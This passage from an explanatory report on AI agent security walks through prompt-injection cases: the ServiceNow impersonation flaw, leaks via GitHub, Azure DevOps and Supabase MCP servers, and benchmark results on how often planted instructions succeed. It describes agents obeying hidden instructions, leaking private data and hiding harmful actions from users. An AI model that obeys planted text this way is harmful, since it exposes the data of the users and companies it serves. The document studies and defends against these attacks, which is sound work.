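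Costello writes that the identity weaknesses alone would have posed relatively little risk. Virtual Agent was originally limited to tasks that developers had defined in advance, and its replies on these connections did not go to the attacker. An attacker might have sent support staff a false message in a colleague's name. Agents made these weaknesses far more serious, because an attacker could describe a goal in ordinary language and leave the agent to work out how to achieve it.

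The Record Management agent, which had copied the ticket in the discovery experiment, came with every installation of the AI agent application. According to AppOmni's BodySnatcher account, the agent could create records in arbitrary tables, including the one that assigns roles to users. In the demonstration, Costello started without an account and ended with a new one that had full administrator rights. The attack worked even if the agent was not deployed to a chat channel, as long as it was active and the impersonated user was allowed to run it.

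The tool that created the records was in supervised mode, and the agent asked for confirmation. But it asked the user who had made the request, and the attacker was impersonating that user and could approve it. Confirmation through a separate channel, such as a prompt on the real administrator's phone, would have avoided this weakness.

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and on 30 October ServiceNow fixed most of the systems it hosts. Customers who run ServiceNow themselves had to install an update. ServiceNow disclosed the flaw on 12 January 2026 and knew of no real attacks, as The Hacker News also reports. Two days later, CISA recorded no exploitation but judged that an attack could be automated and could give complete control of the affected system.

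MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026) gives the flaw a CVSS score of 9.3. AppOmni called it the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far, although EchoLeak received the same score and ForcedLeak a slightly higher one. The record describes the impersonation, but ServiceNow classified the underlying weakness as "execution with unnecessary privileges" rather than as a failed identity check. That category describes the problem with the agent better than the problem with the connection that let the attacker in.

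ServiceNow replaced the shared credentials and removed the Record Management agent. The second step was not needed to stop that particular impersonation, but it also removed the second agent used in AppOmni's discovery experiment. Customers can still build agents with similar powers.

AppOmni recommends requiring a second proof of identity whenever an outside account is linked to a ServiceNow one, and reviewing new agents before deploying them. It also advises administrators to deactivate unused agents. AI Control Tower, ServiceNow's tool for overseeing AI systems, lists agents that have been idle for more than 90 days.

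## Connectors that join one system to another: Azure DevOps, GitHub and Supabase

An agent with access to several systems can carry information between them, even if the systems are not otherwise connected. A company may have good reasons to let an agent read customers' support tickets, read private source code and reply to customers. An agent with all three permissions could follow instructions in a customer's ticket and copy source code into its reply. In the ServiceNow experiment, two agents had to combine their tools to move restricted text, but a single agent with enough connectors can do this alone.

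Researchers published three such cases in 2025 and 2026, involving GitHub, Microsoft's Azure DevOps and the database service Supabase. Each attack needed only one MCP server, because the same platform held the attacker's text, the private data and a place where the attacker could read the result.

### Counting the routes

Suppose a software company connects an agent to its help desk, its private code repository and a mailbox:

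```
Help desk (tickets)        --+
Repository (private code)  --+--> AGENT --+--> Help desk (replies)
Mailbox (all messages)     --+            +--> Mailbox (sent email)
```

A leak needs a place where outsiders write and the agent reads, a place where the agent can read secrets, and a place where the agent writes and outsiders read. If *W*, *S* and *P* are the sets of such places, the number of possible routes is

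$$N = |W| \times |S| \times |P|$$

The help desk is in *W* and *P*, because customers write the tickets and read the replies. The repository is only in *S*. The mailbox is in all three sets, because it receives email from outsiders, holds private messages, and lets the agent send mail.

| Connectors | *W* | *S* | *P* | Routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help desk | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Help desk and repository | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
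| Help desk, repository and mailbox | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

The mailbox adds seven routes. Someone who reviewed the mailbox alone would find only one of them, in which an outsider's email makes the agent send out a private message. The other six also pass through the help desk or the repository. If every system belonged to all three sets, *n* systems would give *n*³ routes.

This count is simplified, since a help desk often holds secrets too, such as another customer's address. It also doesn't measure how often planted instructions work, but it shows which restrictions matter most. Disconnecting the help desk would still leave two routes, while preventing the agent from writing anywhere that outsiders read would leave none. Willison's lethal trifecta is based on the same reasoning.

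### GitHub: from a public issue to private repositories

GitHub stores software projects in public or private repositories. Any GitHub user can open an issue (a bug report or request) on a public repository, and anyone can read its pull requests (proposed changes to the code). Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test in which the company's researchers planted instructions in an issue and extracted data through a pull request.

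The researchers set up an account with a public repository for a simple game and several private repositories. They planted instructions in an issue on the public repository, then had Claude 4 Opus use GitHub's official MCP server to look through that repository's issues. The agent read the planted text, fetched data from the private repositories and put it in a new pull request on the public one. Anyone could then read about the user's private projects, salary and plans to move to South America.

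Invariant Labs announced a "critical vulnerability" in the GitHub MCP server, but its report explains that the server's code was not at fault and that GitHub could not solve the problem with server-side patches alone. The explanation is more accurate than the announcement. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out that the agent could reach the private data because it was working through the user's account. The user had permission to make every request that the agent made.

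The user also had a chance to stop the attack, because Claude Desktop, the application in the test, asks for approval of each tool call by default. Invariant Labs notes, however, that many users choose "Always Allow". The company reports one successful demonstration and no success rate. It also says that many off-the-shelf detectors miss the attack, but it gives no figures and sells a competing product.

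GitHub's closest public response came in August 2025, when it announced that its MCP server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens (GitHub, 2025). The announcement describes much the same danger, in which public issues and comments trick an agent into revealing credentials. The scan runs on the server, so it protects users of any assistant. But it would probably have missed everything that leaked in the test, because a salary or a plan to move abroad lacks the recognisable format that credentials often have.

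### Azure DevOps: a reviewer's rights in other projects

Azure DevOps is Microsoft's service for planning, building and releasing software. A company divides its work into projects and gives employees access to the ones they need. A project can contain code, a wiki and pipelines, which build and release software automatically.

On 21 July 2026, Manifold Security published an attack by its researcher Francisco Rosales. *Invisible Ink* (2026), an article from the security company Secure.com, describes how it worked. An attacker with contributor access to one project opened a pull request with instructions hidden in its description. The web page didn't display the hidden text, but Microsoft's MCP server passed it to the agent.

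When a reviewer asked an agent to examine the pull request, the agent started a pipeline in a project that the attacker had no right to use. It also read a confidential wiki page and posted its contents as a comment on the pull request, where the attacker could read them. Manifold got this result with two coding agents, GitHub's Copilot CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code.

The agent used the reviewer's own access, as Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, also reports. Microsoft's engineers present this arrangement as a strength. In InfoQ's *Azure DevOps Remote MCP Server Reaches GA* (2026), Farhan Shahnewaz of Microsoft writes that security teams ask about an assistant's access before anything else, and that this one has only the permissions already held by the developer using it. That was also true during the attack. In the notation used earlier for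 maker credentials, the contributor gained indirect use of

$$T \cap \bigl(A(\text{reviewer}) \setminus A(\text{contributor})\bigr)$$

Reviewers are usually more senior than the people whose work they check and often cover several projects, so this difference can be large. Automatic reviews add to the danger because, if a company runs an agent on every new pull request, the planted text takes effect without anyone asking for a review, and perhaps without anyone reading the result.

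Users of the server already knew about the risk. Guidance from Defra, the UK's environment department, was online by June 2026. *Azure DevOps Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server* lists both instructions hidden in bug reports and the confused deputy problem.

Microsoft had already added Spotlighting, its technique for marking outside text, to the server. According to *Invisible Ink*, Spotlighting covered the tools that return pipeline output and wiki pages but not the tool that returns pull request descriptions. Marking the descriptions too might have made the attack less reliable.

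Microsoft's security team acknowledged and triaged the report, but as of 22 July it had not released a fix or assigned a CVE number. Two weeks later, Microsoft's *Azure DevOps Remote MCP Server is generally available* (2026) announced the full release of a Microsoft-hosted version. In the announcement, Microsoft promises "secure, contextual access" and does not mention Manifold's finding. Microsoft keeps the tools in the hosted and local versions aligned, so customers of either have reason to ask whether it has fixed the flaw.

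### Supabase: an identity above the database's own rules

Supabase hosts databases for other companies' applications. Those companies can use row-level security, database rules that determine which rows each user may see. In a support system, for example, the rules can let each customer read only their own tickets.

In mid-2025, the company General Analysis showed how an agent could get around these rules. In its example, a developer asks the assistant in Cursor, a code editor, to list the latest support tickets through Supabase's MCP server. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) quotes General Analysis's explanation that the assistant uses the "service_role" identity, which bypasses all row-level security. The assistant also reads messages written by customers.

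Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) gives a matching account. Instructions planted in a data field directed the agent to collect private data and write it to a text field that the attacker could see. The attacker didn't need access to the private tables, because the agent copied their contents into the ticket.

In the GitHub and Azure DevOps cases, the platform checked every request against the user's rights and correctly allowed it. In the Supabase case, the rules that separated one customer from another did not apply to the agent at all. If *T* is again everything the agent's tools can request, the two arrangements give it

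$$T \cap A(\text{user}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad T \cap A(\text{service\_role})$$

An administrator can limit what a GitHub or Azure DevOps agent can reach by reducing the user's access, but changing a user's row-level rules in Supabase does not affect an agent that uses service_role.

Like maker credentials, the service identity can expose data even without an attacker. If support staff share the connection but are each allowed to see only one region's customers, an honest question could return tickets from every region. In the published case, the developer may well have been allowed to read the whole database, so the main harm came from the customer's planted text.

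Supabase treats the problem as a risk of connecting any MCP server to private data, and it relies largely on settings that its customers have to choose.

| | GitHub | Azure DevOps | Supabase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could write | Any GitHub user | A contributor to one project | A customer with a support ticket |
| Whose rights the agent used | The user's | The reviewer's | service_role's |
| What it could reach | The user's private repositories | Other projects the reviewer could open | The database, regardless of row-level rules |
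| How data got out | Public pull request | Comment on the pull request | Text field the customer could see |
| Vendor's response | Scan for credentials, August 2025 | Report triaged, no fix by 22 July 2026 | Read-only mode recommended, customer must turn it on |

### Read-only mode

All three attacks ended with the agent writing something, so a read-only agent would not have completed them. Supabase recommends using its read-only mode by default, but customers have to turn it on by adding a setting to the server's URL. The server then runs queries as a database user without write permission, so the database rejects any write the model attempts. The mode also disables other tools that create or alter things.

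Microsoft's documentation of the hosted server for Azure DevOps labels most tools as read or write. Read-only mode blocks the tools that start pipelines and post comments but still lets the agent read wiki pages. With this mode on in Manifold's test, the agent could have brought the confidential page into its context but could not have posted it on the pull request.

Read-only mode applies to one server at a time. If the same agent also has an email tool, it can read the page in Azure DevOps and send it by email. Read-only mode also does not prevent leaks through the displayed answer, as in EchoLeak.

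The effect of removing write access depends on the job. Shahnewaz gives InfoQ an example that needs only read access. When a build fails, he asks the assistant which stage failed and why, instead of opening five browser tabs and scrolling through a four-thousand-line log. The restriction would affect a reviewer more, because the agent could draft comments but the reviewer would have to post them. An agent meant to create work items or open pull requests could not do its job without write access.

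A company can also turn off groups of tools. The hosted Azure DevOps server offers all of them by default. If a reviewer enables only the repository group, the agent can't run pipelines, read wikis or explain a failed build, but it can still copy code from another project into a comment. Enabling the pipeline group in read-only mode lets the agent explain failed builds without letting it start a release.

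Microsoft (2026) gives similar advice for MCP connections in general. It tells customers to disable "Allow all", enable only the tools an agent needs and require human approval for high-impact actions. This configuration takes more work than accepting the defaults, and someone has to redo it when the agent's job changes.

### One project per session

Invariant Labs proposes a rule that limits an agent to one repository per session. Software outside the model blocks any request from the agent that names a different repository or owner from an earlier request. Under this rule, the agent in the GitHub test could have read the planted issue but could not then have opened a private repository.

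The rule can remove many routes at once. A developer might have two public repositories and ten private ones, with outsiders able to write only in the public ones. An unrestricted agent then has 2 × 10 × 2 = 40 routes from a public issue through a private repository to a public pull request. The rule removes all 40 because no session includes both a public and a private repository, but the developer can still use the agent on all twelve.

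A similar rule for projects would have stopped the agent from running the other project's pipeline in the Azure DevOps case. The settings Microsoft documents for the hosted server restrict tools and writing, but none limits the agent to one project. Since the server returns a project's data only to its members, a company could get a similar effect by giving the agent an account that belongs to only one project.

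It would not have helped with Supabase, where the tickets and the private data were in the same database. *Supabase MCP lets AI query your projects* describes a project-scoped mode that removes tools for managing the whole account. That protects a company's other projects, but the agent can still move data between tables in the chosen one. The boundary has to separate the attacker's text from the secrets, and it may not match how a platform divides its projects.

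A session limit also interrupts legitimate work. A developer may want an agent to find out why an update to a shared library broke an application in another repository. Under the limit, this takes two sessions, and the developer has to carry the findings between them. If the developer pastes in an entire issue, or the assistant saves it in memory, planted instructions can reach the second session as well.

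### Narrower tokens

An access token can limit what an agent can reach before the session starts. In *GitHub MCP exploited*, a forum discussion of Invariant Labs' report, losvedir points out that GitHub's fine-grained tokens can cover a single repository. With a token for only the public game's repository, the agent would have had no private data to leak. GitHub would have enforced the limit itself, so the user would not have needed extra software.

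Invariant Labs objects that token permissions are often too rigid and restrict what an agent can do. The company sells the software that enforces its session rule, so it has a commercial reason to say this, but narrow tokens are inconvenient. The developer with twelve repositories would need to create and maintain up to twelve tokens, and choose the right one each time. Many people would rather create one token that covers everything, which restores all forty routes. A narrow token is more practical for an automatic reviewer that always works on the same repository.

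*Invisible Ink* recommends tokens limited to the project under review for Azure DevOps too, but the hosted server makes this harder. Users sign in through Entra, Microsoft's account directory, and the assistant receives their full permissions, so there is no separate token to narrow. According to InfoQ, an advantage of this design is that no long-lived token sits in a configuration file where someone could steal it. The local server has accepted personal access tokens since April 2026 (Microsoft, 2026), but Microsoft recommends the hosted server wherever possible. A company that uses the hosted server can still limit the assistant by restricting the permissions of the account that signs in.

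In Supabase, the equivalent of a narrower token is a database role that is subject to row-level security or can access only the tables needed for support work. The developer could still ask for the latest tickets. However, developers often use these agents to find faults in a database or change its schema, which may require the broad access that made the attack possible.

A participant in a July 2025 forum thread on the Supabase finding suggested splitting the work between two model contexts instead. One would read the tickets, the other would query the database, and ordinary code would enforce rules about what could pass between them. The ticket text would never reach the model that can open private tables, although an over-permissive rule could still let a harmful request through. Cursor had only one context, so a company that wanted this separation would have to build its own agent, write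 the rules and give up the convenience of asking one assistant about everything.

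## Tests of how often planted instructions succeed

Most of the published cases, including AppOmni's and Invariant Labs' demonstrations, show that an attack can work but not how often it does. Researchers measure the success rate by exposing an agent to many planted instructions in simulated applications and counting how often the agent achieves the attacker's goal. The success rate depends heavily on who writes the attacks. A fixed set of attacks succeeded against one defence 2% of the time, while attacks that researchers had adapted to that defence succeeded 96% of the time.

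### How AgentDojo builds a test

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from ETH Zurich and Invariant Labs, for example, uses four sets of simulated applications: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and an online bank. The workspace has an inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive full of invented data, and the agent has 24 tools for reading and changing them.

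Each test combines two tasks. The user task is an ordinary request, such as counting and summarising the appointments on a certain day. The injection task is the attacker's goal, such as emailing a security code to an outsider. The researchers plant instructions for the second task in data that the agent has to read for the first. They pair every user task with every injection task in the same set of applications, which gives

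$$40 \times 6 + 21 \times 5 + 20 \times 7 + 16 \times 9 = 629$$

tests from 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks.

After the agent finishes, ordinary code checks what changed in the applications. It determines separately whether the agent did what the user wanted and whether it did what the attacker wanted. Some benchmarks use another language model to judge this, but Debenedetti and colleagues avoided that because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

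They report three scores:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- Utility under attack is the share of tests in which the agent completes the user's task, with no harmful side effects, despite the planted instructions.
- The attack success rate is the share of tests in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal.

Without the first two scores, an agent that did nothing would look perfectly secure. A weak model can also look secure, since it may try to obey planted instructions and fail. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that AgentDojo therefore also runs each injection task as if the user had asked for it. If the agent can't do the task even then, its failure to do it for an attacker is little evidence that it is secure.

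### Why the 2024 results are out of date

Models from 2024 completed less than 66% of AgentDojo's user tasks even without an attack. Attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in under 25% of tests, and adding a separate detector lowered the success rate to 8%. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because they were better at carrying out the attacker's instructions.

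Researchers still use AgentDojo, which has grown to more than 900 pairs of tasks. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran it on 13 models. However, the original figures describe old models facing generic attacks, and developers have since made their models more resistant to such attacks.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, found that a low success rate for old attacks can be misleading. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes tests of the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models on AgentDojo. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI's staff worked with the UK AI Security Institute to write new attacks for this model, using some of the workspace tasks. These succeeded 81% of the time on tasks the staff had held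 back. The new attacks also worked in the other three sets of applications, which suggests that an attacker doesn't need to know much about the company's systems.

Debenedetti and colleagues built AgentDojo so that others could add attacks and defences. They warned that it is easy to design a defence that stops a single known attack.

### Microsoft's LLMail-Inject challenge

Microsoft and several partners invited the public to attack a simulated email assistant whose defences they had described in advance. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports that 839 people made 461,640 submissions over two phases, from December 2024 to February 2025 and in March and April 2025.

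Each participant wrote an email to an imaginary employee, who then asked the assistant a fixed question. The assistant gathered emails to answer it, and the participant won if the assistant sent a specified message to a specified address. In the first two levels, the assistant always read the participant's email while summarizing recent mail. In the third and fourth, it read the email only if its search retrieved it. The fourth level also required stealing a profit forecast from another message, much as EchoLeak did with real company data.

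The organisers combined these four levels with two models and five defences, giving 40 versions of the challenge. The models were Microsoft's Phi-3-medium and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The defences were:

- Spotlighting, Microsoft's technique for marking outside text
- Prompt Shield, the Microsoft classifier described earlier
- TaskTracker, which looks inside a model for signs that outside text has changed its task
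- an "LLM judge", a language model that the organisers asked to flag injections
- all four together

Participants knew how the defences worked and learned which steps each submission had passed. They could not see the assistant's answers or its system prompt, and they were not penalised for failed attempts.

Complete success was rare. In the first phase, the assistant retrieved about 362,000 of 371,000 emails, and 180,000 of those escaped detection. Only 7,200 of the undetected emails made the assistant try to send a message, and about 3,000, or 0.8% of all submissions, got every detail right. Undetected emails triggered the sending tool about 4% of the time, compared with 19% for emails that a defence caught, possibly because wording subtle enough to pass a detector is less likely to steer the model.

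The share of submissions that succeed is a poor way to compare defences, because teams made hundreds of attempts at some versions and reused what they learned on others. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore also calculated the share of teams that eventually succeeded. The middle column below shows this share for GPT-4o-mini on the fourth level. The last column shows how many of the successful attacks from the first phase each detector caught when the researchers reran those attacks.

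| Defence | Teams that beat it | Attacks caught in the replay |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shield | 60.0% | 60.4% |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% | Not a detector |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% | 76.1% |
| LLM judge | 31.8% | 99.4% |
| Combined | 16.6% | 99.7% (the three detectors) |

The LLM judge caught 99.4% of attacks in the replay, but nearly a third of the teams that faced it in the challenge beat it. Participants had written many of the replayed attacks for other defences, while a team facing the judge could keep trying until an attack succeeded. Across all levels, teams that beat the judge failed an average of 506 times first, compared with 89 for Prompt Shield. The judge is therefore much harder to beat, but it costs more to run, and an attacker who can automate submissions could easily make 506 attempts.

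Detectors also flag some legitimate mail. The organisers set the classifiers to wrongly flag fewer than 5% of harmless messages in their calibration data. At 5%, an employee who receives 100 harmless emails a day would have five of them flagged. A stricter setting would catch more attacks but also flag more harmless messages, such as a supplier's request for a signed order by Friday.

On the levels with long contexts, Spotlighting stopped almost every attack on Phi-3. But Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that the model couldn't cope with the complicated formatting, and they consider the GPT-4o-mini results more realistic. If they are right about Phi-3, it would have been little use to the employee either, which shows why AgentDojo scores useful work separately.

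For the second phase, the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked close copies of earlier attacks. No team then beat the full combination of defences on GPT-4o-mini. This is encouraging, but the organisers made several changes at once, so we can't tell which ones helped. The second phase also left out the two levels that depended on search.

Abdelnabi and colleagues later replayed attacks from the challenge on models that had not taken part. The attacks made GPT-4o send an unauthorised email 58% of the time, GPT-5 mini 47%, and GPT-5 with high reasoning 22.8%. On earlier agent benchmarks, GPT-5's rate was at most 0.2%. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, had scored below 5% on AgentDojo and similar tests, but the replayed attacks succeeded against it 32% of the time. The human-written emails were more varied than the standard attacks, and many read like ordinary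 business correspondence.

Newer models did better against attacks that another model had written. GPT-5.4 wrote 500 new emails from a summary of the participants' methods. Ninety (18%) worked on GPT-5.4-mini and ten (2%) on GPT-5.2. Nobody revised the emails that failed, so these rates don't show what a persistent attacker could achieve.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations published a broader test of persistence, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). They tested 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original papers. Ten were relevant to prompt injection, and the other two mainly addressed jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden answers out of a model.

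The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence. One method was an automated search that proposed an attack, scored the result and used the score to improve the next one. They also ran a contest with more than 500 participants. For most of the 12 defences, the attack success rate rose above 90%.

AgentDojo's own attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the outside text. The adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against each. Against Meta SecAlign, it raised the attack success rate from 2% to 96%.

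Classifiers did slightly better. The search got past three of them, including Google's Model Armor, more than 90% of the time and a fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. MELON, which runs the agent twice and looks for actions caused by outside text, let through 76% of attacks when the search had no information about the defence and 95% when it had full details of how MELON works.

On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together found a successful attack in every case.

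These percentages measure something different from the 0.8% in LLMail-Inject. The search could revise an attack many times before the researchers recorded a result, so 96% is closer to the share of scenarios in which it eventually succeeded than to the chance that one email works. Nasr and colleagues gave it plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort that took. They also warn that the rates for different defences aren't comparable, since they followed each defence's original test procedure.

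The search also had the advantage of receiving the classifiers' confidence scores, which a stranger emailing a company would rarely see. However, an attacker can buy access to the same commercial assistant, practise on it, and send only the emails that worked. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks. The 12 defences they tested did not include designs such as CaMeL and FIDES, which limit what a misled agent can do. A later section covers those designs.

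### Figures from 2026

The largest public test in 2026 was a contest run by the security company Gray Swan with CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. At least one attempt succeeded against each model. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

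An attack counted as successful only if the agent took a harmful action and, in most scenarios, also hid it from the user in its final answer, so the headline rates are lower than the rates of harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the concealment requirements in about 53% of those, which gives a headline rate of 8.5%. If the action is stealing a customer list, a company would care more about the 16%, because the list is stolen whether or not the agent admits it.

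Across the 13 models, general ability had only a weak and statistically insignificant relationship with vulnerability, which does not support AgentDojo's finding that better models are easier to attack. Within the Claude family, the most capable model was the hardest to attack. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes that such comparisons can help customers choose a model. The choice could matter a great deal, since the highest attack success rate was 17 times the lowest.

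Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for attacks of this kind, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to aim for. That bound is doubtful for a skilled attacker, because the average includes beginners' failures and a small number of participants accounted for a disproportionate share of the results. Most of the models ran with their reasoning mode turned off, and the one model tested both ways was harder to attack with it on.

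Developers publish their own figures in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 separates results by setting, number of attempts and safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, the attack failed in all 200 attempts, even without safeguards. When the agent operated a computer through its screen with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the success rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A single rate quoted for this model could therefore be as low as 0% or as high as 78.6%, depending on the test conditions.

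OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6, as updated on 3 August 2026, are averages over several test environments. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, indirect injections, which arrive in content from tools, succeeded in 3.77% of attempts on the Sol version, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna. Direct attacks, in which the user types the hostile text, succeeded only about 0.05% of the time on Sol. These rates don't show whether GPT-5.6 is safer than Opus 4.6, because OpenAI and Anthropic used different attacks and tasks.

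Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on an external test of indirect prompt injection. Anthropic replaced both models with version 5.2 in November, and Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) notes that the new system card also covers prompt injection. A company that relies on a published rate should therefore check that it was measured on the model its assistant currently uses.

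### What a 1% success rate means

The calculation used earlier for the finance agent applies to any success rate *p* and any number of attempts *k*, as long as the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of another. The probability of at least one success is

$$P_k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If an assistant resists 99% of malicious emails, and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 100 has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

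By the same formula, keeping the chance of any success in 1,000 attempts below 10% requires *p* to be no more than about 0.0001, or one in 9,500. None of the models in the Gray Swan contest came close to that. Only the hostile texts the assistant reads count as attempts, and these will usually be a small part of everything it reads.

Real attempts are rarely independent, so repeating them raises the success rate less than it would if they were. When CAISI repeated five injection tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. Independent attempts would have reached 80% after only two tries and practically 100% after 25. In the Opus 4.6 test, the rate rose from 17.8% after one attempt to 78.6% after 200, but about eight independent attempts would have been enough.

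The likely explanation is that the average hides large differences between scenarios. Suppose a planted text works 10% of the time in ten of a company's 100 workflows and never works in the other 90. The average rate is 1%. If an attacker tries 100 times in each workflow, the ten weak ones will almost certainly fail and the others never will, so the attacker succeeds in 10% of workflows and not 63%. In general, if workflow *i* has its own rate *p*ᵢ, the share of *n* workflows in which the attacker succeeds at least once is

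$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right] \;\le\; 1-(1-\bar p)^k$$

where *p̄* is the average rate. The two sides are equal for repeated attempts only when every workflow has the same rate. The company in this example has less to fear from most of its workflows than the 63% suggests, but it also has ten that an attacker can count on, and the average doesn't reveal which they are.

Repeating a planted instruction can also fail for simpler reasons, such as a filter that catches the same text every time. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* ran its models at temperature zero, a setting that removes most of the randomness in their answers, so repeating an identical test would add little. In a real company, the security team may also notice the first few attempts and block the sender.

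Other dependencies help the attacker. People learn from their failures, as the rise from 11% to 81% in CAISI's results shows, and a method that works once may work on other targets. Dziemian and colleagues tried 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 on the other models, where they succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time. Attackers who start with the most resistant model may therefore find the rest easy.

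LLMail-Inject contains further evidence that attackers' chances vary widely. For Prompt Shield, teams failed an average of 89 times before their first success, with a reported spread of 426. The spread would have been about as large as the average if every submission had the same independent chance of success. Some teams succeeded almost immediately and others needed thousands of attempts, so the average describes few of them well.

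The same model can also have several correct success rates, depending on what the researchers count. Dziemian and colleagues report three for Claude Opus 4.5:

| What they counted | Result |
|---|---|
| All attempts by participants | 0.5% succeeded |
| Attacks that had already beaten at least one model | 2.5% succeeded |
| Scenarios in which anyone succeeded at least once | 35.1% (13 of 37) |

The first figure helps estimate the chance that an average participant's next attempt will work. The last figure is more useful to a company that expects a determined attacker, because it measures how many kinds of task someone eventually subverted.

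### Why the rate does not measure damage

An attack success rate gives every successful attack the same weight, however much harm it does. CAISI's 57% average covered five tasks, including sending a harmless email, running a malicious program, and emailing out a user's five largest files before deleting them and demanding a ransom. The ransom task succeeded much less often than some of the others, but CAISI points out that a company still has to take it seriously.

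Expected loss, the probability of an outcome multiplied by its cost, is a better measure than the average success rate. Suppose a planted text has a 40% chance of causing an unwanted email that costs £10 to deal with, and a 0.5% chance of exposing a database at a cost of £1 million. The expected losses are £4 and £5,000 respectively. The average success rate is about 20%, almost all of it from the far less costly email. These costs are invented, and real ones are hard to estimate, but even rough guesses would rank the two risks correctly.

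The damage from a successful attack depends mostly on what the agent can access. Restricting the PipeLeak agent to the lead under review, for example, might not have changed the attack success rate, but it would have left little to steal. An administrator who compares models only by attack success rates would miss this improvement, which is often easier to make than lowering the rate.

### Tests with workplace permissions

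Newer benchmarks give the agent more realistic work. AgentDyn, which *StepGuard* (2026) uses alongside AgentDojo, has longer tasks involving shopping, GitHub and daily life. It also includes helpful instructions from third parties, so a defence that ignores everything in outside text will fail at legitimate work. The Gray Swan contest included reviews of code changes and approval workflows, and its harmful actions resembled the agent's normal tasks. In one scenario, an agent sorting email marks an urgent contract deadline as read, which would be harder for a monitor to detect than a transfer to an unknown bank account.

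Access rights have received less attention in these tests. AgentDojo's workspace and LLMail-Inject's mailbox each hold one user's data, and the agent is supposed to have access to all of it. They can show whether a stranger's email misleads the agent, as in EchoLeak, but not whether an agent gives a warehouse employee a file that only its maker may open. They also cannot reproduce AppOmni's ServiceNow attack, which moved text from a ticket the attacker couldn't read to one he could.

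A test of those failures would need at least two simulated employees with different rights, an agent that both can use, and a record of who may read each document. Its scoring code would check who could see the agent's output as well as what the agent did. It should also include honest questions with no planted text, to catch leaks through maker credentials. These leaks don't depend on chance in the way that the success of planted instructions does. If the permissions allow such a leak, an administrator can often find it by checking the agent's configuration, without running the model.

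## Checking a deployment for excess access: Microsoft's ten misconfigurations

Many access problems come from settings that are visible in an agent's configuration, so an administrator can find them before anyone exploits them. In February 2026, Microsoft published a list of ten misconfigurations that its security researchers repeatedly see in customers' agents. Each comes with at least one Microsoft Defender query that searches a company's agents for that misconfiguration. Microsoft wrote the list for Copilot Studio, but most of it applies wherever employees build their own agents.

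| What it affects | Misconfiguration | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Who can reach the agent | Sharing with the whole organisation or broad groups | Limits on sharing |
| | No authentication | Sign-in required across the environment |
| What the agent can reach | Maker credentials | End-user credentials |
| | Passwords or keys written into the agent | Storage in a separate key vault |
| | MCP tools that nobody maintains | Policies on which tools makers may add |
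| | No instructions for an agent that chooses its own tools | Clear instructions and runtime checks |
| What can leave | Email whose recipient or content the model chooses | Fixed recipients or approved domains |
| | Direct web requests | Official connectors |
| Who is responsible | Dormant agents, connections and actions | Regular review and removal |
| | Agents whose owner has left | A new owner or retirement |

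Some of these settings grant access, while others make existing access more dangerous. A key written into an agent gives access to anyone who can view the agent's definition. Missing instructions don't grant access, but they leave the model freer to use a tool in ways its maker never planned. Direct web requests could also be listed under "what the agent can reach", since they can bypass the identity checks that connectors provide.

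The remedy for email, a fixed recipient, would have blocked the way data left in ShareLeak and PipeLeak. The model could still have followed the planted instructions, but the email would have gone to someone the company had chosen.

Dormant agents matter because a published agent still responds after everyone in the company has forgotten it. Microsoft's queries find published agents that nobody has used for 30 days, and administrators can quarantine an agent while they decide whether to delete it.

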